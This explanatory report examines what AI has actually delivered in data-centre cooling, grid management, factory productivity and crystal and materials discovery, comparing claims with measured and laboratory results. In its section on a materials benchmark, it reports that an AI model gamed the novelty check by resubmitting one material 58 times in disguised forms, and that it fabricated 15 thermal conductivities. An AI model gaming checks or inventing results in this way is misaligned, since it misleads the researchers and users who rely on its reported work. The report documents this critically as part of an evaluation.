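|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Two chiller plants | Retuned controller on alternate days | 3 months each | 9% and 13% of plant energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Cooling units in two server rooms | Default controllers at similar server loads | Over 2,000 hours in all | 14–21% of the units' energy, relative to the servers' |
| Meta | Supply fans in one region | Earlier control rules | Since 2021 | 20% of fan energy |
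| Gamble and Gao | Google's data centre cooling | Performance before AI control | 9 months | 12%, rising to about 30%, per unit of cooling |

The first row is the strongest evidence and shows the smallest savings. Sellers' figures tend to come with less detail. Schneider Electric, which makes building controls, says its AI cuts energy use by up to 22% and saves up to $49,300 per building a year (The Datatech Times, *Schneider Electric*, 2026). Both figures are best cases, and the average could be far lower.

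Some of the newest projects are more cautious than Google's 2018 system. In October 2026 the company Phaidra began installing its AI in data centres run by Aligned. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes the AI as read-only. It looks for early signs of faults and advises staff, but cannot change settings. NTT Data and the air-conditioning maker Daikin plan to let AI control cooling, but Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes their project as a proof of concept.

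Operators' attitudes help to explain the caution. For the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators what they would allow a well-trained AI to do. 71% would let it analyse sensor data and alarms, but only 31% would let it adjust set-points within fixed limits, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it reconfigure equipment. Actual use is probably lower, since these figures show only what operators would permit. The researchers attribute operators' reluctance partly to a lack of public case studies, because companies with experience keep their results from competitors.

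### The ceiling on better settings

How much better settings can save depends on how far the equipment is from its best possible performance:

largest possible saving = 1 − (lowest achievable energy use ÷ present energy use)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computers draw, so it shows how much energy could still be saved on cooling and other overheads. The average in the Uptime survey is 1.52, which means that for every 100 units of energy that go to computers, another 52 go to overheads. Google reports an average of 1.09 for its own sites in 2025. If AI cut all overheads by 30%, the average site would use about 10% less energy in total, and Google's would use 2.5% less. Eliminating Google's overheads entirely would save only 8%.

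The Chinese result is also smaller when measured against the servers' energy use. In one of the two rooms, the cooling units' consumption fell from about 4.4% of the servers' consumption to 3.4%, so the 21% saving equals about 1% of what the servers used.

Data centre operators made the cheap improvements long ago. Donnellan and colleagues report that average power usage effectiveness (PUE) fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, as operators let server rooms run warmer, separated hot air from cold and tuned their controls. In the twelve years since, it has fallen only to 1.52, with most of the improvement coming from new buildings.

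Within a single plant, Luo and colleagues found that their AI saved least when the weather was hot and demand was high. They suggest that the machines were then running close to full capacity, which left the AI few ways to improve their operation. Software therefore helps least on the days that determine how much equipment an owner has to buy.

Nobody knows exactly how efficient existing facilities can become, and AI can show that people had underestimated the limit. One of Google's data centre operators told Gamble and Gao he was surprised when the AI used winter weather to make colder water than usual. But each such discovery gives a one-off gain, while the number of data centres keeps growing. According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), Google's data centres became more efficient in 2025, but its electricity use still reached a record.

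### Power grids

A power line can often carry more than its official limit. Current heats the wire, and a hot wire stretches and sags towards the ground. At the highest safe temperature, the heat from the current balances the heat that escapes:

I²R = heat lost to the air and by radiation − heat gained from the sun

Here I is the current and R is the wire's resistance. Operators have traditionally set the current limit by assuming a hot day with little wind, and kept it for a whole season. Dynamic line rating recalculates the limit from the actual weather. If a breeze doubled the right-hand side, the safe current would rise by a factor of √2, or about 41%. AI can help by predicting the wire's temperature from forecasts and a few sensors.

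The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, says in *Energy and AI* (2025) that AI could let operators gain "huge amounts" of transmission capacity without building a line. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* puts the figure at up to 175 gigawatts, which may exceed the growth in data centres' power needs to 2030, according to an article on the Italian site RiEnergia. The comparison is loose, because extra line capacity doesn't generate the power that data centres need. Much of that capacity also disappears on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioning pushes up demand. The gain is limited to lines where heat restricts capacity, and many long lines are restricted by voltage or stability instead.

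*Grid operators using AI applications by category, 2024*, which draws on an IEA survey, reports that several grid operators, mostly in Europe, already use dynamic line rating, while many in East Asia do not. Only one Asian respondent used AI for it.

AI also forecasts demand, wind and sunshine. Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so they keep spare power plants ready in case a forecast is wrong. If an operator holds 1,000 megawatts against forecast errors and a better model cuts the errors by a fifth, it might stand down 200 megawatts. A third use is faster simulation. Before approving a plan, operators check that the grid would survive the sudden loss of any line. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 single failures to check but 499,500 pairs. A neural network can quickly estimate the outcome of each case and pass the worrying ones to a slower, exact program, but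 it could miss a dangerous one.

In both uses, a more accurate or faster calculation saves nothing until an operator acts on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that data centre researchers rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy saved.

The IEA also estimates that AI could save up to $110 billion a year in running and maintaining power plants by 2035 if companies widely adopt existing applications, but it calls the broader effect hard to quantify. Both this figure and the 175 gigawatts are computed predictions, the lowest grade of evidence. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, repeats an estimate that AI can shorten power cuts by 30–50% by locating faults. That is possible only where finding the fault takes at least that share of the outage, since a crew still has to drive out and make the repair.

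There is still a good case for trying to get more from existing lines. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* argues that this costs less than building new ones and is the fastest way to serve more demand.

### Process control, maintenance and inspection in factories

A factory can use the same kind of loop to control a furnace or a chemical reactor, but mistakes made while the system learns can do more damage. A poor setting on a production line can spoil the product, whereas one in a cooling plant wastes some electricity for a few minutes. In the IEA's scenario, which also models potential savings, AI saves 8% of the energy used in light industry, such as electronics and machinery, by 2035.

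Predictive maintenance uses vibration, temperature and other readings to estimate which machines will soon fail, so that workers can repair them at a convenient time. Its value depends heavily on how common and how costly failures are. In an invented example, a site has 1,000 pumps, of which 10 will fail next month. A model catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the healthy pumps, so only 15% of its roughly 59 alerts are correct. Inspecting every flagged pump at $200 each costs $11,800. Catching a failure early might save $10,000 on a critical pump, or $90,000 in total, but if each pump has a spare beside it, the saving might be only $1,000 per pump, or $9,000 in total, which is less than the inspections cost. One site's result may therefore not carry over to another that uses the same software.

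The savings are also hard to verify. Once workers replace a suspect bearing, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. A fair test would either leave some flagged machines unrepaired, which few managers would accept on important equipment, or compare similar groups of machines with and without the software.

In visual inspection, a camera photographs each product and a model looks for defects. Training the model has a fixed cost, so inspection pays best on long runs of identical parts. A workshop that makes small custom batches may never collect enough pictures of any one product to train the model. Someone still has to trace each defect to its cause and fix the machine.

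### Do factories that adopt AI become more productive?

A good result on one machine may hardly affect the whole factory. If energy is 3% of a factory's costs, cutting the energy bill by a tenth lowers total costs by 0.3%, and installing the software could easily cost more than that in the first year.

The best evidence on whole factories comes from *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the US Census Bureau. In a mandatory survey of about 28,500 American plants, 22.8% used any AI in 2021. Most of these plants used it sparingly, and the figure falls to around 8% when adjusted for how much of the work relied on AI. The survey predates the chatbots that appeared from late 2022, so it mostly describes AI that predicts and classifies.

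In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that plants with more AI produced more, but were also larger and had more machinery. After they adjusted for these and many other differences, a plant one standard deviation higher in AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

The second method follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and compares each with its own past, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012. The loss by this method was around 2%. Because these data predate the pandemic, the pandemic is less likely to explain the dip in the 2021 data.

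The third method gives a far larger loss, 44%. It relies on whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. The economists assume that this answer affects productivity only by changing how much AI the plant uses. On that assumption, the 44% applies to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample. The figure deserves little weight as an estimate of the loss's size, because plants without the barrier used only about 8% more AI. If that means 0.08 standard deviations, the method divides a small difference in productivity by 0.08, which magnifies any error from the assumption about twelvefold. The economists checked groups of plants where expertise made no difference to AI use, and found no sign that it affected productivity there. All three methods give a negative early effect.

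Later, between 2017 and 2021, firms that had already used more AI grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker. Among younger plants, a one standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity over the four years. Economists call a dip followed by a rise a J-curve. The data do not record when each firm adopted AI, so nobody can tell how long the dip lasts or whether the later growth made up for it. The growth figures also leave out firms that adopted AI and then closed, so they overstate the recovery a manager deciding today should expect.

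The losses were mostly at older plants. McElheran and colleagues found that plants at least 25 years old dropped useful practices when they adopted AI, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure those workers knew the production targets. They attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to this, by comparing a 32% loss with a total of 68%. But these losses multiply rather than add, so the share is closer to a third on a logarithmic scale.

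Plants that adopted AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff in the short run, which suggests that they were reorganising production. Young firms and firms trying to reach new markets did better. Plants that make a few products in a continuous flow had a smaller dip, perhaps because steady production is easier to predict. Other plants in the same company seemed to benefit even if they used no AI. Their labour productivity was an estimated 40% higher, but that figure comes from a version of the third method and needs the same caution.

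### Old controls, poor sensors and the cost of a mistake

When the Census Bureau asked plant managers what prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43% cited cost and 28% said it was difficult to find a use for it. Only 12% cited a lack of expertise, and about 1% cited uncertainty over regulations or standards. Most of these plants had not yet let AI run a machine, so uncertainty over regulations or standards may become a more common concern as more of them try.

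Adding AI to an existing facility involves preparing old equipment. Before Luo and colleagues ran their test, the buildings' control systems had to be changed to accept outside instructions and switch back safely. There were plenty of past data, but they were of limited use because the old controllers had used the same settings for months. Models trained on those data did not take the settings into account, so the AI had to collect new data, at about 300 readings a day. In older data centres, a major upgrade may also mean shutting down servers, and 27% of respondents to the Uptime survey work in one more than 15 years old.

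Sensors also drift. Luo and colleagues found thermometers that gave different readings for the same water, and that jumped suddenly when someone recalibrated them. Dirt gradually makes chillers less efficient until a technician cleans them. The AI learned to correct for some of these problems, but if a plant lacks a sensor, someone has to buy one and physically install it.

Safety rules are hard to write down. The facility managers could recognise dangerous situations when they saw them, but had never had to list them all. The final list contained 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on conditions in the plant, and these sometimes conflicted, leaving no allowed setting.

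Google's AI controller was also difficult to certify, because an inspector tests a particular version and this controller retrained itself every day. To address this, Google put fixed limits on the AI in the local controls, which engineers can test separately. These limits protect a plant only against dangers that someone has anticipated.

The owner must also decide who pays if the AI causes a failure. Among 77 operators in the Uptime survey whose worst recent outage was at least significant, 71% put its cost at $100,000 or more, and 19% at over $1 million. An operator who saves $50,000 a year on cooling would lose money overall if the AI caused more than one extra million-dollar outage every 20 years. A three-month trial cannot rule out a failure that rare, so the owner needs either a much longer record or a vendor willing to cover the loss.

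## From a predicted crystal to a made material

Software can run a plant closer to the limits of its materials, but engineers need different materials to change those limits. For example, a chip insulator that carried away more heat would let manufacturers stack chips that would overheat with current insulators. AI has made it very easy to propose candidates for such materials, which is the first step in the search. Public databases list millions of hypothetical crystals, far more than chemists have made, and researchers disagree about how many of them anyone could make.

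### Seven steps from an idea to a sample

In a crystal, the same small group of atoms repeats in every direction. To propose a new crystal, a program has to specify which elements it contains, in what proportions, and where each atom sits in the repeating group. Getting from there to a sample usually takes seven steps:

1. A program generates structures, either by swapping elements in known crystals or with a generative model that has learned from them.
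2. A neural network trained on earlier calculations estimates how stable each structure is, and researchers drop the worst.
3. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation, gives a better estimate for the structures that remain.
4. DFT or another neural network predicts useful properties, such as stiffness or the ability to conduct electricity.
5. A chemist or a program proposes a recipe: the starting powders, the temperature, the time and the surrounding gas.
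6. A chemist or a robot carries out the synthesis, often by heating the mixed powders in a furnace for hours or days.
7. Researchers identify the product by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and the researchers look for the structures whose calculated patterns fit it best.

The first five steps are cognitive tasks. The sixth is physical, and the seventh starts with a physical measurement.

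A compound counts as stable if its atoms have less energy in that arrangement than in any mixture of other compounds:

stability margin = energy of the best competing mixture − energy of the compound

Researchers give both energies per atom, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). For comparison, the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* that barium titanate, a ceramic used in capacitors, lies 262 meV per atom below a mixture of barium oxide and titanium dioxide. That mixture is one of many competitors a program has to check, and if a low-energy competitor is missing from the database, an unstable compound will look stable. Compounds with lower energy than every competitor lie on the convex hull, and the rest lie above it.

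### What DFT leaves out

DFT is useful because it needs no sample, but Pires and colleagues put its typical error in a compound's energy at tens of meV per atom, about the same size as the stability margin of most compounds. Databases therefore often disagree about which compounds are stable. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) looked up 31 compounds that appear in more than one database and found that 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

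Predicted properties can also be far off. For Sr₂ZnP₂, a possible solar-cell material, the most common version of DFT gives a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to conduct) of 0.80 electronvolts, while a version known to work better for band gaps gives 1.50.

Standard DFT calculations also describe matter at absolute zero, whereas chemists make most of these compounds at hundreds of degrees or more. At a temperature T, the arrangement that wins has the lowest free energy:

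F = E − TS

Here E is the energy and S is the entropy, which is larger when the atoms can be arranged in more ways. High temperatures therefore favour disorder, in which two elements share the same sites at random. If the two elements are present on those sites in equal amounts and mix perfectly, the TS term equals k_B T ln 2 per shared site, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin that is about 60 meV.

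SrSnS₂ shows how much disorder can matter. Half of its atoms are metals, so perfect mixing of strontium and tin would lower its free energy by about 30 meV per atom at 1,000 kelvin. The ordered compound lies only 6 meV per atom below its ingredients, strontium sulfide and tin sulfide. Mixing also takes some energy, so the net reduction would be smaller, but Pires and colleagues still expect a furnace to produce the disordered version, whose properties could differ from those predicted.

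A DFT calculation of a finished crystal's energy also does not show how the material forms. Manufacturers usually make barium titanate from barium carbonate and titanium dioxide, which do not react at absolute zero. In a furnace, the carbonate gives off carbon dioxide and leaves barium oxide. Some of this oxide then reacts with barium titanate that has already formed, producing a different compound, Ba₂TiO₄. The sample becomes pure only after that compound has reacted with the remaining titanium dioxide.

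Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms have no easy way to rearrange. For the same reason, chemists have made many compounds that lie above the convex hull. A positive stability margin is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for making a material.

### GNoME and the crystals that are probably disordered

In November 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that used neural networks to choose candidate crystals and density functional theory (DFT) to check them. DeepMind reported 2.2 million new structures, about 380,000 of them stable. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as calling this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

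In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) picked ten of the list's 384,870 stable entries at random and found a known structure that matched each one, usually with higher symmetry. The entries looked new mostly because DFT has to put whole atoms in definite places, so it turns one disordered crystal into many ordered ones. The same artificial ordering appears in an entry outside this sample, where terbium and samarium occupy separate sites, although the two metals are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. About 11% of the stable entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which nobody could use in bulk.

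Ten entries are a small sample, but a broader estimate gives a similar result. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on about 119,000 experimentally measured structures to predict from the chemical formula alone whether elements would share sites. It was right for 90% of the structures held back for testing. It labelled 80–84% of GNoME's compounds as disordered, against 39–47% of those in the Materials Project, an older public database. The lower figure in each range comes from a stricter threshold, at which the network wrongly labelled just under 5% of the ordered test crystals as disordered.

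Jakob and colleagues consider the estimate quite uncertain because GNoME's formulas are unlike most of those the network learned from. One difference is the number of metals. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) reports that 81% of the four-element GNoME compounds it considers possible to make contain at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds chemists have made. More metals mean more chances that two of them are similar enough to mix.

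Direct calculations support the suspicion for some entries. In *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026), researchers swapped similar atoms between sites in 23 GNoME crystals and 10 real ones. The swaps raised the energy by a median of 0.1 meV per atom in the GNoME crystals and 36 meV per atom in the real ones. In 18 of the 23 GNoME crystals, the different orderings were interchangeable even below room temperature. The researchers had picked crystals that already looked suspicious, so these figures do not apply to GNoME as a whole.

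DeepMind's announcement described the 380,000 as materials "that we predict to be stable", based on calculations. Jakob and colleagues also defend such databases, because an ordered model can give a rough idea of a disordered material's properties. Even if their estimate is right, roughly 90,000 to 110,000 of the 554,054 GNoME entries they analysed would still be ordered candidates, far more than chemists could try by hand.

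### The dispute over A-Lab

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, was built to make predicted compounds without human help. One model, trained on recipes from the literature, chose starting powders based on those used for similar compounds, and another chose the temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders and measured the X-ray pattern, and other software interpreted it. If less than half of the sample was the target, the system tried another recipe.

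The A-Lab's developers first reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds were new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better, or chemists had already reported the target. Leeman and colleagues also judged that automated analysis of such patterns was not yet reliable.

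The developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been included in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and called four inconclusive.

The two groups disagree partly over what counts as making the target material. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) counts a partly disordered form of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues treat it as a different material. By the developers' definition, A-Lab usefully showed that software could plan and carry out syntheses that were new to it, but the evidence that it discovered new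 materials did not withstand scrutiny.

Only 30% of A-Lab's 353 recipes worked, and slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make. The team later reground some samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets. The system also improved its recipe for CaFe₂P₂O₉ by changing the reaction path. The first route passed through two compounds that were almost as stable as the target, leaving only 8 meV per atom to drive the last step. A route through a different compound left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

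### MatterGen's showcase compound

With MatterGen, which Microsoft presented in January 2025, a user instead specifies the desired properties, and the model generates crystals meant to have them. To show that this worked, Microsoft's researchers had one of the predicted crystals synthesized, the hard oxide TaCr₂O₆. They found that tantalum and chromium shared sites in the sample's crystal structure and reported it as a disordered version of the new compound.

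Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified the material as essentially a compound other chemists had reported in 1971. The older compound has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. It was in the reference data that Microsoft used to check whether predictions were new, and the training data contained three ordered versions of it. The published drawings of the two structures look different, but they match when one is rotated by 90°.

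Microsoft predicted a compound in which tantalum makes up 33% of the metal atoms. Juelsholt refitted the original X-ray data and got 43%, which is closer to the older compound's 50%. He says his figure may also be off, because the data came without details of the instrument. Even a compound with 33% tantalum would belong to a series of mixtures that chemists already knew. The older compound is also harder to compress, so the new proportions brought no obvious benefit.

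The MatterGen researchers had acknowledged that disorder and symmetry cause trouble for generated crystals. Their example still passed their novelty check, which suggests that automatically comparing a crystal with a database is not enough to establish that it is new. A single example cannot show how often this happens, but *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of apparently new generated crystals may belong to families with a known disordered parent.

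### How often predictions work in the laboratory

In a better test in 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients for each compound together with an electric arc, then reheated some samples at 1,000°C for a week to give the atoms time to settle into order.

Eight of the 34 formed the predicted structure or a close alternative with the same composition. Three of the eight had already been reported in older literature that the databases did not fully cover. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new compounds. The other 26 mostly formed disordered structures related to the predicted crystal or split into several compounds, often known ones.

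The physicists also used Jakob and colleagues' network to predict disorder in the compounds on their list. None of the 14 compounds with a predicted probability of disorder above 50% formed as predicted. Eleven compounds had a probability below 20%, had lower energy than the competing mixtures in one large database, and had stable atomic vibrations according to a calculation. All eight successes were among these eleven. This is a striking result for filters that need no new DFT calculations, but the researchers chose the filters after seeing the outcomes, so the filters still need to be tested on new compounds.

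Success rates in other laboratory tests range from zero to almost 100%:

| Test | Tried | Formed | New compounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed database predictions, arc melting | 34 | 8 | 3 | Di Gianluca and colleagues |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36, including disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues | Szymanski and colleagues |
| One well-understood family of three-element compounds | 16 | 15 | 15 | Cited by Di Gianluca and colleagues |
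| Sulfides and selenides in unexplored systems | 15 | 0 | 0 | Cited by Di Gianluca and colleagues |
| Another set of database targets | 16 | 7 | 1 | Cited by Di Gianluca and colleagues |

The best result came from a family of materials in which chemists already had good intuition about what would be stable. The researchers also chose targets with large computed stability margins. For the six that came out pure, the margins were at least 130 meV per atom, well above DFT's usual errors. Prediction can therefore work very well if researchers choose where to apply it.

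X-rays do not always identify a sample conclusively. Iron and cobalt atoms differ by only one electron, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. For two of their 34 samples, Di Gianluca and colleagues could not tell whether iron and cobalt had separate sites or shared them, and they counted both samples as disordered.

### From 2.4 million crystals to one superconductor

Superconductors carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. ElementsClaw, a system from Renmin University and Alibaba, combines neural networks that calculate properties with language models that read the literature. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of graphics-processor time and kept about 68,000 candidates, or 2.8%. A laboratory that made and tested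 one a day would need about 186 years.

The team instead looked for relatives of compounds it had already tested. It picked out several with predicted critical temperatures above 9 kelvin and made one, Zr₃ScRe₈, which superconducts at 6.5 kelvin.

Li and colleagues report four new superconductors in all, but the other three came from an earlier, smaller search, in which ElementsClaw screened 72,000 known crystals and selected 1,524 with a predicted critical temperature above 4 kelvin. Published studies had already reported whether 543 of these were superconductors, and 158 (29%) were. A second network, trained on those results, pointed to compounds of rhenium with zirconium and either hafnium or vanadium. The team then chose a known compound whose superconductivity nobody had recorded, a newly generated one, and one that GNoME had listed with the wrong structure.

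| Compound | Origin | Critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | The screen of 2.4 million crystals | 6.5 K |
| HfZrRe₄ | Generated by ElementsClaw | 5.9 K |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | GNoME entry with a corrected structure | 3.5 K |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | Existing database of known crystals | 2.5 K |

Two more mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium also superconducted, while Zr₂VRe₃ formed as planned but barely superconducted. Li and colleagues attribute this to magnetism in its vanadium atoms, which their training data did not capture. Six successes out of seven is a high rate, but the team chose materials similar to known rhenium superconductors.

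The generated compound may also be less new than it looks. HfZrRe₄ has the same composition as an equal mixture of HfRe₂ and ZrRe₂, both of which ElementsClaw had listed as known superconductors. Hafnium and zirconium are one of the most similar pairs of elements, so Cheetham and Seshadri's objection applies here too. The compound's novelty depends on whether the two metals occupy separate sites.

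None of the four would improve on existing superconductors. Niobium-titanium, the usual wire in hospital scanners, superconducts up to about 9 kelvin, and some copper oxides do so above 100 kelvin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that standard DFT is inadequate for copper oxides and other unconventional superconductors, so their method is weakest for the kinds of material likely to be most useful.

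### Can language models write the recipe?

Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, published in August 2026, tests whether language models can find new insulators for stacked chips and explain how to make them. A material must conduct heat at more than 20 watts per metre-kelvin and have a dielectric constant below 10. It must also be stiff, with a Young's modulus of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus of at least 6 gigapascals, and calculations must show that its atoms vibrate stably.

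Seven models together produced over 500 materials that the company counts as new. Only one, from GPT-5.6 Sol, came with a recipe graded plausible. Recipes so flawed that a reviewer would not try them made up 81% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, 88% from Claude Fable 5, 96% from Claude Opus 5 and 100% from Kimi K3. Most failed because they gave no reasonable way to form the intended crystal.

Specialists in thin films wrote the criteria, and a language model applied them after the specialists had checked and calibrated its grading. The result is an expert opinion about recipes, most of which nobody has tried. The company sells materials discovery, so it benefits if general-purpose models look promising but incomplete. In August it was working in its laboratory to make the one plausible material, and it promised to try to make any others that models propose.

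The count of computed materials can also be unreliable. In one earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, and the novelty check did not recognise the duplicates. In another, it made up 15 thermal conductivities in a row. Proof checkers such as Lean make this kind of cheating hard in mathematics, but Pires and colleagues point out that materials science has no equivalent, because checking a recipe takes a laboratory and often weeks of work.

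The benchmark also has no human comparison. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine et al., 2026) provides one for an easier task. Chemists and a language model each wrote recipes for members of a well-studied family of layered oxides, and the researchers tried them all. For known compounds, the first recipes worked 83% of the time for the chemists and 75% for the model. For unknown compounds, the rates were 17% and 22%. Success there meant evidence of any new compound, even if it wasn't the target. The standard errors were 8 to 10 percentage points, so both differences could be due to chance.

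Writing a recipe for a genuinely new compound is therefore hard for people too. The two studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other. For example, powders of a familiar oxide are much easier to make than thin films of an unfamiliar crystal.

Chance still contributes to the discovery of new materials. The Johns Hopkins chemists meant to grow crystals of a terbium compound in a platinum crucible, but the barium carbonate reacted with the crucible and formed Ba₃PtO₅, a new compound with a type of structure that nobody had reported.

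Better tools may help newer models. Pires and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after the models in the benchmark, a database of calculated reactions between 193,416 stable compounds. For barium titanate, 688,006 pairs of starting compounds would put all the barium and titanium into the product. Only 284 of these leave a by-product that a laboratory could easily remove. Using the database, the model rejected one solar-cell candidate, SrSnS₂, and wrote a synthesis plan for another.

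That plan has not been tested in a laboratory, and the examples come from single runs. The group also found that ranking reactions by the energy they release does worse than chance at picking the starting materials chemists use. The most energetic reactions often involve substances that nobody would handle in air.

### How new the predictions are, and why crystals have no AlphaFold

Most crystals discovered so far resemble ones that were already known. Among 167,500 known crystals grouped by structure, 82.9% of new formulas belonged to a family that already existed when they were discovered. The share that started a new family fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s. A predicted compound can still be useful if it resembles known ones, since many high-temperature superconductors and battery materials came from extending a known family.

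Predicted crystals tend to lie further from these families than the real crystals researchers set aside for comparison. MatterGen's predictions come closest, followed by GNoME's. Artificial ordering may explain part of the distance, because it changes how a crystal's structure is described. Being close to known chemistry makes a predicted crystal more likely to be possible, but also more likely to be a known one described differently.

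People who hope for faster progress often ask for a materials equivalent of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold works well partly because the sequence largely determines the shape, and because living cells build all proteins with the same kind of machinery. A crystal's formula determines much less. Carbon can be graphite or diamond, and the same steel can be hard or soft depending on how fast it cools. Many useful properties also depend on grain boundaries, surfaces and defects, which a model of a perfect crystal leaves out.

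AlphaFold also had the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of well over 100,000 measured structures. Inorganic chemists have a comparable archive, with about 220,000 entries, but records of how people made each material, including failed attempts, are much scarcer. Bassen and colleagues note that published recipes often omit critical details, and that even the chemists may not know some of them. In their own study, two trials of the same written recipe sometimes gave different results.

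Smit and Garcia (2026) conclude in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated. This fits the laboratory tests, where the best results came from a family of materials that chemists already understood. This need may lessen as robots produce more consistent records, but someone has to make the samples first.

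## From a laboratory sample to a material in use

A new material can take more than ten years to go from idea to product, according to *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* (Khan, 2026). Many never become products. Amazon, which buys materials for data centres and packaging, says that materials that pass their laboratory tests usually fail later because they cost too much to make, wear out quickly, or cannot be produced in large quantities (*Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials*, Newsroom America, 2026). These problems appear after the discovery, so faster discovery does not remove them.

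### Five stages, and which ones take the time

Discovery means finding a material with a useful property. Optimisation adjusts its composition and processing until it performs well. Scale-up moves production from laboratory samples to reliable output at industrial volume. Qualification is the set of tests a material must pass before an industry will use it. The last step is to build a supply chain of mines, suppliers and factories that can provide enough of the material.

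The lithium-ion battery went through these stages fairly quickly. John Goodenough's group at Oxford reported its key ingredient, lithium cobalt oxide, in 1980. Akira Yoshino built a working prototype in Japan in 1985, and Sony sold the first cells in 1991, mostly for camcorders. Mass-market electric cars followed nearly twenty years later. Titanium aluminide, an alloy about half as dense as the nickel alloys it replaces in jet engines, took longer. General Electric developed its version in the late 1980s, and turbine blades made from it entered airline service in 2011.

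Histories like these rarely divide cleanly into stages, so the table uses an invented project of 20 years.

| Stage | Years today | Instant discovery | First two stages 6 times faster | Later stages also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Optimisation | 4 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Scale-up | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Qualification | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
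| Total | 20 | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Overall speed-up | 1 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2.5 |

Instant discovery would shorten the project from 20 years to 18, a speedup of only 1.11 times. Doubling the speed of the last three stages, without speeding up the laboratory work, would cut the total to 13 years. This is a year less than if discovery and optimisation both took no time.

Cheap discovery also lets a company start with more candidates, a benefit the table leaves out. If each candidate has a 5% chance of surviving the later stages, and they succeed or fail independently, starting with twenty raises the chance of getting at least one product from 5% to 64%. But the company then has to pay for twenty rounds of scale-up and testing. AI would help more if it could predict which candidates are easy to manufacture.

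### Why the later stages are slow

A factory that makes 10 gigawatt-hours of lithium-ion cells a year needs something like 15,000 tonnes of cathode powder, about 15 billion times as much as a one-gram sample. Chemical processes work differently at larger scales. For example, many reactions release heat in proportion to their volume, but a vessel loses heat only through its surface. A vessel ten times as large in every direction holds 1,000 times the material but has only 100 times the surface, so each kilogram loses heat a tenth as fast. A reaction that stayed cool enough in a flask may overheat in a tank. Engineers then have to change the recipe, which can also change the product.

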